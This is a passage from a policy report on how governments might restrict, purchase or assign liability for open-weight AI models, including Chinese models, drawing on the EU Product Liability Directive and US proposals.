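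A hosting site can block a model before many people have downloaded it, but a ban six months later would leave many copies in circulation, as Civitai's ban on models of real people did. Cloud companies would also have trouble recognising a banned model that someone had renamed and slightly altered, unless they inspected their customers' files.

MacCarthy compares the enforcement problem to gun control. Gun laws save lives, although some people oppose them on the ground that criminals will get guns anyway. Governments also ban child sexual abuse material, although they can't remove every copy. That ban is a closer parallel because anyone can copy a file almost for free, whereas someone has to make and transport each gun. It suggests that a ban on a dangerous model could deter many people and let police punish some others, even if copies of the model always remained.

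MacCarthy expects a ban to make dangerous models unattractive to ordinary companies. That would reduce accidents, which careless companies can also cause. As Amodei argued in July, a ban would do much less to prevent deliberate attacks. Legitimate users would therefore bear most of the burden, and hosts would have to pay for checks. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* warns that banning Chinese models would weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. It compares this to the high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which have raised prices.

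The trade restriction that officials considered for Moonshot would limit the company's purchases of American technology and might slow work on its next model. But K3 would remain available to everyone who had downloaded it, including people in the United States.

### Government purchasing

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) reports that the chairs also want to build up American open-weight models. They worry that companies are becoming dependent on Chinese models that would take years to remove.

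A purchasing ban is easier to enforce than a general one, because agencies can write it into contracts and refuse to pay companies that break it. It could protect government systems from hidden faults in foreign models, but it would do little to prevent misuse, because criminals could still use the same models. Contractors would have to replace cheap models with more expensive ones, and taxpayers would eventually pay much of the difference.

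Governments can also use their purchasing power to reward developers for safer models. Hedlin proposes that the US government promise to pay American developers for open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and would not take shares in the companies. This would cost tens of billions of dollars, but it would give developers a reason to invest in safeguards that still work after the weights are published, such as filtering the training data.

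Such a standard would work only if the government tested models with their refusals removed. Hedlin also suggests that closed developers sell open-weight developers the right to distil their models. That would give American open-weight companies a legal way to catch up, but it could shorten the time defenders have before a dangerous ability becomes public.

### Liability after release

Liability law makes people pay for harm they have caused, so it can apply even when copies of a model cannot be recalled. A court could find that a developer was careless in publishing weights after inadequate testing. The prospect of paying damages might then persuade other developers to test more carefully.

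The AI Act does not determine who must compensate people harmed by AI. From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so people who suffer certain kinds of harm from a defect need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. This exemption protects volunteers and many researchers, but it may not cover a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers.

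Liability under the directive also depends on who controls a product after sale. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect that arises later if it still controls the product, for example by supplying updates. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability. The developer of a closed model could therefore remain responsible for it for longer. If someone alters a downloaded model, that person could become responsible for the new version, but may be anonymous or have no money, leaving the victim without compensation.

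In the United States, most such cases would depend on state law. A victim suing for negligence would usually have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The developer could answer that a criminal altered the model and chose to misuse it. The victim could reply that the developer should have expected this, since people routinely remove refusals from open-weight models. A record of worst-case tests could help either side, depending on the results.

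Claims over downloaded models can also be harder to prove, because a court can order a closed developer to hand over its records, but there may be no records of how a downloaded model was used. The same liability rules could therefore lead to more successful claims against closed developers, even if open and closed models cause the same amount of harm.

Making hosts liable would give victims a defendant who is easier to find. The order that the White House was considering in July 2026 would reportedly have made American hosts of Chinese models liable. Hosts might then check models more carefully, or they might remove many harmless ones to avoid lawsuits. Such removals would hurt small developers and researchers most, because hosts earn little from their models and so have little reason to accept legal risk for them.

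### Models from other countries

MacCarthy regards jurisdiction as the real enforcement problem. American officials cannot easily enforce rules against a foreign developer or a data centre abroad, whether the model is open or closed. MacCarthy proposes making safety checks a condition of selling any model in the United States and seeking cooperation with China. Excluding open-weight models from the review reduces this leverage, because most of the leading Chinese models have open weights.

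Threatening to cut off access to the American market puts less pressure on open-weight developers than on closed ones. A closed developer loses its revenue from American customers if the government bars it from the market. An open-weight developer may earn some money from its hosted service, but people can keep downloading its model for free. The threat would still matter to a company that wants American businesses to use its paid service.

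China may have its own reasons to restrict some releases. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that officials are moving towards a tiered system. Developers could freely release models with basic capabilities, while the most advanced models would need a security review and the most sensitive would stay inside China. Such a system would contradict the assumption that Chinese developers will publish everything they build, and could give the two governments something to negotiate about.

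A Chinese security review would not necessarily protect people in other countries, because it might stop a model that threatened China's interests and approve one that mainly endangered foreigners. Cheung and Wang also see Chinese support for open weights as a way to make up for a shortage of computing power, so strict limits would have a drawback for China. Hedlin thinks the American and Chinese governments could agree on common standards more easily if both countries had leading open-weight models, because each would be giving up something similar. If the United States had no such models, China might see a proposal to restrict them as an attempt to hold back its industry.
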